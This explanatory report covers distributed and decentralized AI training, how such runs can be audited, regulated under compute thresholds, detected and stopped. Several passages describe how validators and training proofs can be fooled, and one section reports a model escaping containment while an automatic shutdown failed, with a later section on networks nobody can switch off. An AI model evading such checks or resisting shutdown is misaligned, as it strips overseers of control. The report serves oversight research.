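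Two results suggest that training methods may affect some abilities more than others. Decoupled DiLoCo without its grace window lost more performance on vision than on text, and the nanochat model trained with DiLoCo fell further behind after fine-tuning. Stale samples might change how readily a model exploits reward errors, though the one relevant test found no sign of this. None of these experiments compared refusals or used enough seeds to measure how much results vary between them.

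If the concern is right, synchronously and asynchronously trained models should still behave differently when they have the same loss and have had identical safety training. The differences should be largest for behaviour that depends on rare examples held by one worker, and they should grow with the synchronization interval. Shuffling the data across workers should remove most of them. A bias that comes from the local steps themselves, such as one toward flat regions of the loss landscape, would remain after shuffling.

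However, later safety training and the choice of data may matter far more than how machines divide the work. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers harmed safety much less than fine-tuning it on answers written by people, so the content of the data appeared to be the main cause of the harm. If data and safety training matter most, a synchronous and an asynchronous model should resemble each other as much as two synchronous ones do, and changing the dataset should alter refusal rates much more than switching from synchronous to asynchronous training.

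Differences in pretraining can still affect a model's behaviour after safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that applied identical post-training to branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final stretch of data. Chang and colleagues, who also discuss this experiment, note that the branches refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after the full post-training. The experiment changed the data, so it doesn't show that asynchronous training would have a similar effect. But a test that stopped after supervised fine-tuning could miss a difference that appears later.

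A direct test is feasible at small scale. Chang and colleagues have released their code, safety-trained models and the judge's labels, which could serve as the synchronous half of the comparison. They found no detectable effect from moving a run to different hardware, so another laboratory would need to pretrain only the DiLoCo or asynchronous models, on the same data and to the same loss. Repeating runs takes much more compute at larger sizes. In an earlier study of random seeds that they cite, each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

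## Checking contributions and reconstructing a run

An investigator has to know what happened during training to find out whether asynchrony changed a model's behaviour, or to trace a fault to its source. This is fairly easy for a synchronous run, because it has one sequence of weights and the developer can fix the order of the data in advance. Regular checkpoints save the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random-number generator. Anyone with a checkpoint, the code and the data can repeat the steps that followed and see whether they produce the next checkpoint.

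In a DiLoCo run with eight workers and H = 100, the workers take a total of 800 local steps between successive versions of the shared weights. A checkpoint of the shared weights records only the combined effect of those steps. To find out which worker introduced a problem, an investigator also needs each worker's weights and optimizer state.

In an asynchronous run, timing also affects the result. In the earlier example of two machines that stop waiting for each other, worker B's first gradient arrived after five seconds. If it had arrived after 3.5 seconds, its staleness would have been 1 instead of 2, and the staleness of A's second gradient would have been 1 instead of 0. From then on, both workers would have computed their gradients at different weights than in the original run, even with the same data and random seeds.

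| Method | Weights to save | What else determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | One version per step | Data order and random seeds |
| DiLoCo | One shared version per round, plus each worker's own copy | The above, and which data each worker received |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Shared fragments updated at different times, plus each worker's own copy | All of the above, and which workers joined each update and when each received the result |

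### Clocks, snapshots and event logs

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needs the most detailed record because its synchronizer combines updates from whichever workers report in time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how the team keeps one.

The synchronizer and every worker maintain a vector clock, a list of their own step count and the latest count they have received for each of the others, and attach it to every message. Suppose worker 1 is at step 57 and the latest count it has received for worker 2 is 48, so its list is (57, 48). Worker 2's list is (55, 60). Each list is ahead of the other in one entry, so neither worker's current state can have influenced the other's. If worker 2's list were (57, 60), its state could depend on what worker 1 had done by step 57. Timestamps can't reliably show whether one state could have influenced another, because the clocks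 of distant machines disagree slightly.

Vector clocks also make it possible to save the whole system without stopping it. If every machine saved its state whenever it liked, the saved states might contradict one another. For example, the synchronizer's copy could include work from worker 1's step 240 while worker 1's own copy dated from step 230. In the worst case, finding a set of copies that fit together means going back to the start of training. The team uses a version of the Chandy–Lamport algorithm from 1985 to avoid this:

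1. At set intervals, the synchronizer saves the shared weights and its optimizer state, then carries on.
2. Its next messages carry a clock that shows it has reached a checkpoint step. Each worker that receives one saves its own weights and optimizer state.
3. The worker's next message tells the synchronizer that it has done so.
4. The synchronizer also saves any messages that workers sent before their own save but that arrived after its own.
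5. The snapshot is complete when every working machine has replied.

The synchronizer leaves failed workers out of the snapshot, since waiting for them could delay it forever. After a restart, they copy their state from a healthy worker. The snapshot therefore doesn't preserve a failed worker's own state.

Between snapshots, the system keeps an event tape that records, at every local step, the vector clocks, the number of tokens each worker has processed, and any failures and recoveries. During a replay, the synchronizer ignores actual arrival times and follows the tape, so it combines the same workers with the same weightings in the same order. Workers also receive updates, fail and recover at the same steps as before. According to the team, the replayed weights are bit-for-bit identical, whatever the hardware does during the replay.

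### What a replay can establish

If an auditor replays a run from its code, data, starting weights and tape and gets exactly the released weights, no undisclosed training step is needed to explain the model. The auditor can also stop the replay at any point to see when a behaviour first appeared and in which worker's copy of the model. Changing one entry on the tape, such as a particular worker's failure, and replaying the run would test whether that event mattered.

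A match does not prove that the events happened as logged. Google's team uses the same system in its failure tests to replay synthetic tapes from a simulator, which describe runs that never took place. An operator could also deliberately remove a worker and log it as failed. To tie the tape to the real run, the operator could give an outside party hashes of the tape and checkpoints during training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Even then, a match wouldn't rule out a second, secret run.

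A mismatch is also ambiguous, because it could come from a false record or from arithmetic that gives slightly different results on different hardware. The tape fixes the order of events between machines, but each local step also has to be repeatable.

A full replay needs about as much computation as the original run and is more fragile. The original run could continue without a failed worker, but a replay needs the exact workers listed for each update, so if one fails, the replay has to restart from a checkpoint. Replaying only the stretch between two snapshots takes less computation but checks only that stretch.

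### Scoring updates from strangers

Google's record-keeping assumes that one organization controls all the machines. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, so its organizers had to decide which updates to accept. They used Gauntlet, a system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator tests a contributor's outer gradient Δ on a small batch of text and computes

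score = L(w) − L(w − βΔ)

where L is the loss on that batch and β is a small step size. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002.

A contributor's score varied widely between rounds, but rankings within a round were more reliable. Gauntlet therefore turns the rankings into a long-term rating, using a method designed for multiplayer games. To limit the work, validators in the smaller run scored only five contributors per round.

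Gauntlet also checks whether contributors do their own work. Each contributor receives specific text to train on, and an update from someone who trained on it should usually improve the model more on that text than on random text. Checks that need less compute test whether the update arrived on time, in the right format, and from a model close to the validator's. In the smaller run, each failure multiplied part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so five in a row reduced that part by about three quarters.

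In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 active contributors per round, of whom 16.9 had their updates included. The organizers capped each round at 20 updates and attracted more contributors than they needed, so that others could replace any who dropped out. The difference between the two averages is therefore not an error rate. Measuring the error rate would require updates already known to be good or bad.

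An update could also change a rare behaviour of the model and still score well, because such changes barely affect the average loss. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that harmful contributions may go undetected, or do damage before the sender's rating falls.

Gauntlet was designed for synchronous methods, and asynchrony would make its scores harder to interpret. The validator tests every update on the validator's own copy of the shared weights. An update that an honest worker computed from older weights might look harmful on that copy, and if workers always keep different weights, there is no single copy to test against.

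Contributors to both open runs uploaded their updates to online storage that the other participants could read, which is an advantage for record-keeping. In the smaller run, newcomers could catch up by applying stored updates to an older checkpoint. An auditor with the same checkpoint and updates could rebuild the shared weights this way, without recomputing gradients. But the files don't show who produced an update or how. Covenant-72B's figure of at least 70 participants is a count of account numbers, which can change owners.

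### Checking samples from remote machines

Text from contributors is easier to check than gradients. In *INTELLECT-2*, remote contributors generated answers for reinforcement learning, while Prime Intellect updated the 32-billion-parameter model on its own trusted machines. The remote machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted ones, so most of the computation could be checked through the text it produced.

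*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the main check, a method for confirming which model produced a text. While generating an answer, the remote machine stores a compressed 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the values. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

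The comparison has to allow for small differences in arithmetic between machines. With the right model and prompt, at most 28 of the 128 values differed substantially across the GPU types and software that Ong and colleagues tried. They set the limit at 38 such differences. Altered prompts produced at least 67 and different models at least 125, so the tests had no false alarms or misses.

Those tests don't establish how often the method would make errors in a long training run. The hardware comparisons used answers of 512 tokens, while the target lengths in INTELLECT-2's main run went up to 10,000, and numerical differences grow moderately with length. INTELLECT-2 also trained on 4,096 answers per round. If the method wrongly rejected one honest answer in 1,000, checking all of them would produce about four false alarms per round. The system penalized and expelled any contributor whose file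 it rejected. Ong and colleagues add that slight changes to a model, such as a little extra fine-tuning, are much harder to detect than the use of a different model.

The method doesn't check how the machine chose each token, so INTELLECT-2 tested separately whether the choices looked like those of the correct model. It also checked that contributors had answered their assigned questions and had not cut answers short. Producing the records slowed generation by about 1%. Validators checked a random subset of the files and typically finished within a minute.

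Staleness matters here because the validator needs the exact weights that produced an answer. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually rejected answers from outdated versions. An auditor who wanted to repeat the checks later would need an archive of every version, at 62 gigabytes each.

### Robust aggregation and unusual data

Screening can miss bad updates, so many systems also use robust aggregation, which limits how much any one contributor can affect the result. One method is to take the median of the updates instead of the average, and another is to shorten unusually large updates. The 1.2-billion-parameter run scaled every update to the same length before combining them, and Covenant-72B scaled each one relative to the median length.

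These rules can also suppress honest contributions. In the earlier example of a phrase that only one of eight workers has in its data, averaging keeps an eighth of that worker's change in each round. The median of the eight changes is always zero, so the model never learns the phrase. Scaling does less damage, but it shrinks the large update that an honest worker may need when its text is new to the model.

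Gauntlet's scoring has a similar problem. A contributor with text in a rare language may do little to improve the loss on random batches, so the system would rank it low and might leave it out. Lidin and colleagues assume that everyone trains on random samples of the same data, so they expect updates from honest contributors to be similar in size. Under that assumption, they found that equal scaling did no harm in simulations without bad contributors. In the live run, it greatly reduced the effect of faulty contributors.

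Covenant-72B's organizers largely avoided the conflict by supplying the training text themselves. Hospitals or companies with private records couldn't do that. If an update looks unusual, it may be impossible to tell from the update alone whether the data are unusual or something is wrong. Checkers would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the data by someone the owner trusts.

### Repeating part of the training

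Another approach is to check whether a trainer followed the stated procedure, instead of judging the resulting update. In Proof of Learning, an auditor repeats some of the steps and compares the results. If a fraction f of the steps were wrong and the auditor checks n steps at random, the probability of missing all the wrong ones is

(1−f)^n

If 1% of steps are wrong, checking 300 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong step. If only one step in a million is wrong, the chance falls to 0.03%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread cheating but likely to miss a few altered steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also check random samples of training and so give only probabilistic assurance.

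Local updates make spot checks require more computation. To check one DiLoCo worker's outer gradient, the auditor has to repeat all H local steps, starting from that worker's AdamW averages, which the worker doesn't normally share. Checking a single local step instead would require the worker to save its state at every step.

Even an honest trainer may be unable to reproduce a step exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. The auditor can accept small differences, but then small deliberate changes can also pass. The auditor can instead require a fixed order, which slows the GPUs down.

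Exact checks of whether a contributor followed instructions also rule out improvements. Lidin and colleagues point out that a contributor who processes more text than required would fail such a check, even if its update were better. Gauntlet's scoring would reward that contributor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer that doesn't want an auditor to see its data or model can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement could be that a particular step used the data and weights whose hashes the trainer had already published. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proofs of single steps can be combined into one certificate for a whole run. Another kind of proof requires less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of training, but it shows only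 that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses.

Most progress has been in fine-tuning, where only a small set of added weights changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer swaps in unapproved examples or skips or reorders updates. In an asynchronous run, the order of updates isn't known beforehand, so the trainer would also have to commit to a log of the actual order.

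Zero-knowledge proofs have been impractical for large pretraining runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. One existing system needs around 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. These systems also replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with a simpler kind, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

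Their proposal avoids proving every operation:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights, and proves that one step on randomly chosen data follows from them.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
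3. Once those records are fixed, the auditor chooses random steps and random numbers within them.
4. The trainer repeats the chosen steps on its GPUs and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

If 1% of the numbers were wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error. The combined proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

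Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a 405-billion-parameter model that takes $100 million to train. Most of this pays for repeatable arithmetic, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2%. The cost could be much higher when several GPUs share each matrix multiplication, because the available repeatable settings then cut communication speed by 64 to 89%. Storing the weights for the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster of that size. Generating the proofs would add a fraction of a percent to the budget.

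These are projections for an unbuilt system. The team expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The team says nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters, although it also describes earlier proofs of training for larger networks that used simplified arithmetic. If proving the backward pass is impossible, the protocol would need a new design.

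The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training across several data centres. The team expects to add these without a redesign, but local updates would make that harder because each step's proof relies on a single chain of weights. DiLoCo would need a separate chain for each worker and a proof at every round that the chains had been combined correctly. Eight workers would need eight times the storage for weights. Sites would also exchange data only once every H steps, so the auditor would need recording devices inside each site to check the steps in between. An asynchronous run would need all this and a trustworthy event tape.

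Verifying an update confirms that someone did the stated work, but it doesn't show that the resulting model behaves well. A proof that the trainer followed the stated procedure would be just as valid if that procedure trained the model to deceive its users. The proposal allows proofs about the data, for instance that a public classifier flags less than a set share of it, but their value depends on how accurate the classifier is. Even a sound procedure doesn't fully determine behaviour. Chang and colleagues trained models on the same data with different seeds, and the models failed to refuse harmful requests at different rates. An auditor who has verified every step therefore still has to test the finished model.

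## Detecting, regulating and stopping training across many sites

Replays, scores and proofs help only an auditor who knows that a run exists and can demand its records. Both are easy when the run takes place in one large data centre. By 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and the building had a known owner. Spreading a run over many sites can make it harder to detect the run or to demand its records, depending on who owns the machines.

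### One owner or many contributors

Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse distributed training, which has one owner, with decentralized training, which they define as having no central coordinator. No training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025. An organizer chose the model and the rules for taking part in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, so it helps to treat such projects as a third case.

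| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Who can see the run | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, several sites | The owner | The owner; cloud and power companies see parts of it | The owner |
| Many contributors with an organizer | The organizer, perhaps also the contributors | Usually anyone, because the project recruits in public | The organizer, unless contributors restart from saved weights |
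| Network without an organizer | Unclear | Its members, and the public if anyone can join | Nobody alone |

The difficulty for a government depends on who runs the training. An owner who wants to hide a run might succeed, but once officials find it, they know whom to order to stop. A community project is hard to hide because it has to attract strangers, but officials may not find anyone able to stop it.

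### What a compute threshold counts

Most laws on advanced AI apply only above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that thresholds are appealing because developers can estimate compute before training, regulators can verify it afterwards, and it roughly tracks how capable a model is. Because compute is only a rough guide to capability, the article recommends using thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny.

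Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, divided equally among ten sites, so that each site performs slightly more than 10^25. A law that counts all the computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, covers this model wherever the machines are, but a rule that applies the same threshold to each facility covers none of the ten sites.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the whole training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so one site in the state would be enough.

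New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Large developers can already register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and has been in force since January 2026, and an Illinois law follows in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White write that New York's amendments adopted some of California's key definitions. However, developers still have different deadlines for reporting safety incidents, with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

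The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and each of the ten sites in the example would exceed that alone. The Act counts operations cumulatively, including those used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before release.

In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights. A regulator who counted only the weight updates would miss about four fifths of the computation in a run like that. New York's Act counts computing for reinforcement learning, which presumably includes generating answers, though this isn't mentioned in the Act.

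A threshold also has to apply to someone. New York's Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and "person" includes any group acting in concert. The Act therefore probably covers the organizer of a community run, even if strangers supply every machine. A network without an organizer might count as a group acting in concert, but it is unclear who would file its reports.

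The Act's main duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates. Today's decentralized projects are far smaller. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading startups had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025. Any of these startups that trained a frontier model would still have to publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section that sets fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, mentions only large developers.

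No provision of the Act lets officials order a training run to stop. The closest one bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for violating it is $1,000 a day.

Local updates also weaken the link between operations and capability. Epoch AI calculates from the scaling results of Charles and colleagues that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 workers gives a factor of about six. A model trained with 10^26 operations on 10,000 workers might then be only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 1.7 × 10^25, so the threshold would cover a weaker model than lawmakers intended, which is the safer kind of error. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make models below a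 fixed threshold stronger over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that they contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months.

### Watching facilities or watching owners

Dean Ball argued in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that multi-site training undermines compute thresholds. Ball uses "decentralized" for one developer training across several data centres, which this report calls distributed training. The essay's main example is a customer-identification rule. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required data centres to verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train a large model, and the US Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule. Such a rule can miss a run divided among several data centres because it relies on information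 from a single facility.

Ball did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to hide their training this way, and thought training was unlikely ever to spread to millions of home computers. The essay's other objections to thresholds apply equally to training at a single site. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. Raising the threshold exempts small models that have become as capable as older large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

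The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider the fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity, across all their sites, to train a frontier model. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses, and could share these records to detect a run that one customer has spread over several providers. Large data centres would be difficult to build in secret because they are expensive, chips and suitable sites are scarce, and laying fibre to connect them would be conspicuous.

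These positions are more compatible than they sound. Ball shows that a rule for single facilities can miss a training run, while Heim and Pilz argue that a government monitoring the owners would still find it. But most of the arrangements needed to monitor owners don't exist yet. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was moving too slowly. Ball doubts that governments should try, predicting that attempts at control would drive AI development out of sight.

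The argument about fibre has weakened, because Google's run across four US regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary commercial networks can carry. Transformer also notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than pretraining does, so it could remove the need for both large sites and new fibre. The case for watching chip owners doesn't depend on large sites or new fibre, because developers still have to obtain the chips.

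Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that recent algorithms could allow frontier-scale training without large data centres, so rules on computing power must account for this. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. The first three don't depend on finding a large building. Whistleblowers can report a run from the inside, chip tracking follows the hardware from its sale, and accountants can look for spending that a company's declared business doesn't explain.

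A memory limit works because each DiLoCo worker must hold a complete copy of the model. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the weights and AdamW's running averages take at least 60 gigabytes. Adding workers reduces each worker's computation but not its memory requirement, which grows with the size of the model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) arranges similar measures by how intrusive they are. Governments might first limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor. If that failed, they could lower the size at which monitoring begins, which would subject many more owners to it. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled adversary might evade detection. Alternatively, they could assign the search to intelligence agencies. Infrequent synchronization makes these patterns harder for providers to detect. INTELLECT-1's workers, for example,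 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more sceptical view from the scholar Mueller. Mueller argues that AI training is ordinary distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. The paper takes the objection seriously and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs.

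Mueller's objection is strongest against attempts to control all computing. Frontier training needs an unusually large amount of computing on scarce, expensive chips, and local updates don't reduce that amount, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. Rules based on the size of a building will probably fail well before rules based on who owns the chips.

### How far training over the internet can scale

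A large owner can avoid the open internet by using its own data centres and private links, but independent contributors are limited by their home and office connections and by how many machines they can assemble. At the time of the Transformer article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI considered frontier training over ordinary internet connections almost impossible. By December 2025, Epoch AI had reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably technically feasible, though the remaining obstacle was assembling enough machines.

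Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10^22 operations. The table compares real runs and Epoch AI's hypothetical ones with the 10^26 threshold.

| Run or network | Operations | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
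| Volunteer network as large as Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 1/5 |
| Network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining hardware | 3 × 10^27 | 30 times |

Two comparisons suggest that the training networks of 2025 could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The first is with Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, and whose peak is the record for volunteer computing. The second is with Bitcoin's network, where people buy hardware because they are paid for using it. Bitcoin's chips cannot train neural networks, so Epoch AI estimated how much AI hardware the same $30 billion would buy. The range is wide because little is known about how many people would join and how much they would have to be paid.

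Decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, and the largest centralized runs fivefold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (Epoch AI's figure is five and a half). Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will catch up this decade, because they would need far more machines than they have. At the end of 2025, the largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

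Covenant-72B was unfinished when Epoch AI made these estimates. The completed run falls within Epoch AI's existing range for the largest decentralized runs, 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23, so it doesn't extend the trend. The notable multi-site runs later in 2026, by Google and Core Automation, each had a single owner, so they provide little evidence of how many machines volunteers can assemble.

Because legal thresholds are fixed and the frontier keeps moving, a decentralized model could exceed the thresholds years before one matches the best centralized models. If training compute grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralized run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. The trend may well end before it reaches 10^26, since a run of that size in 100 days would need five times the peak capacity of Folding@home.

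### Stopping a run with one owner

A single owner can stop training at every site with one decision. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the pause in its summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

The company also has a central system for stopping individual jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It covers every research workload in which a model produces output, including generating training samples. If the system fails, the models' output also stops.

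The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to intervene. In the incident that led to the September pause, an alert arrived within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Slow detection therefore delays a central halt, and the halt needs a manual backup in case it fails.

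Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop its training. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer would soon run out of fresh samples once the generators stopped. Pretraining needs no output from the model, so the owner would have to separately order the machines that compute gradients to stop. With DiLoCo, that order would have to reach every site, because each worker can go on training alone.

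Protection against failures makes training harder to stop. With a quorum of one, Decoupled DiLoCo can continue as long as one worker is left, so switching off most of the sites would slow a run without ending it. By contrast, OpenAI's halt system stops the work by default if contact with the system is lost.

An owner could combine the two by letting workers keep training when they lose contact with one another, but making each one stop if it loses contact with the control system. A network fault near the control system could then idle every healthy machine, which Decoupled DiLoCo was built to prevent. The owner could reduce that risk with several control centres, but would then have more places to secure.

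### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) advocates a training network with no owner and examines what it would mean for such a network to have no control centre. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, and so has an interest in the answer. In Protocol Learning, contributors receive part ownership of a model in proportion to the computing they supply. The network splits the weights among their machines so that nobody can ever assemble a usable copy outside it. Otherwise, someone could copy the finished model and run it more cheaply elsewhere, which would leave contributors with nothing to own.

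Such a model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to leave at about the same time, and each would lose income by leaving. A valuable model would also attract new participants to replace them. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the approach's most significant long-term risk.

Kryś and colleagues argue that this would be worse than releasing a model's weights. Anyone can copy released weights, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized hardware, most of which is in data centres that a government can find. A true peer-to-peer network could run the model without those data centres. This argument holds only if such a network could perform well enough to matter, which nobody has yet shown for a frontier model.

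Long argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI despite the No-Off Problem. Its design, training data and algorithms would be public, so users would not have to rely on a company's word about hidden or deliberately planted behaviour. Many participants would have to agree to any change to the model, so one person could not easily remove its safeguards. Small countries could own a share of a model they could not afford to train. If the pooled computing power exceeded any single company's, developers would gain more by cooperating than by racing.

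The argument from openness is weaker than it looks. People can't tell how a model behaves from a public recipe, as Chang and colleagues' models showed by varying in how often they refused requests. Contributors could also send harmful updates that validators miss. And because nobody could assemble the weights, outside researchers could query the model but not examine it as a whole, which would make it less open in that respect than a model whose weights anyone can download.

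Openness also conflicts with another advantage supporters expect, which is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized training could draw on private records, such as conversations or data from cars, without the owners handing them over. It could even help countries cooperate, because the data would not have to cross borders. But the public cannot inspect private data, so a run that benefits more from such data can offer less of Long's transparency.

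Shared governance would restrain a lone wrongdoer but might not restrain the participants as a group. Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence. They would also earn the most from a capable model, so those with the most influence over a shutdown vote would have the strongest reason to oppose it. A company's managers face a similar conflict, but a court or regulator can order them to shut a model down.

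The claim about racing depends on scale. Long notes that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. A reward can attract that much investment, but miners compete for a payment that the protocol guarantees, whereas the return for contributors to a model would depend on the model's future value. On Epoch AI's estimates, decentralized projects will stay behind the largest companies for the rest of the decade, so for now they add competitors to the race but do not lead it.

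Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralized AI by how much risk it adds to what already exists, and take no side on whether it is good overall. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene. By that test, the No-Off Problem matters little for a model like Covenant-72B, but it would matter a great deal for a model that could do serious harm if nobody could switch it off.

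Better verification would let an auditor trust the records of a training run that has an owner, but it would make a run without one harder to stop. If a network checks only a sample of contributions and relies on deposits to discourage cheating, a government facing a dangerous run could join it and submit bad updates, at the cost of losing its deposits. Long describes this as a possible emergency measure. Nearly perfect proofs of training that took little compute would prevent this and might leave only physical measures, such as cutting communication lines.
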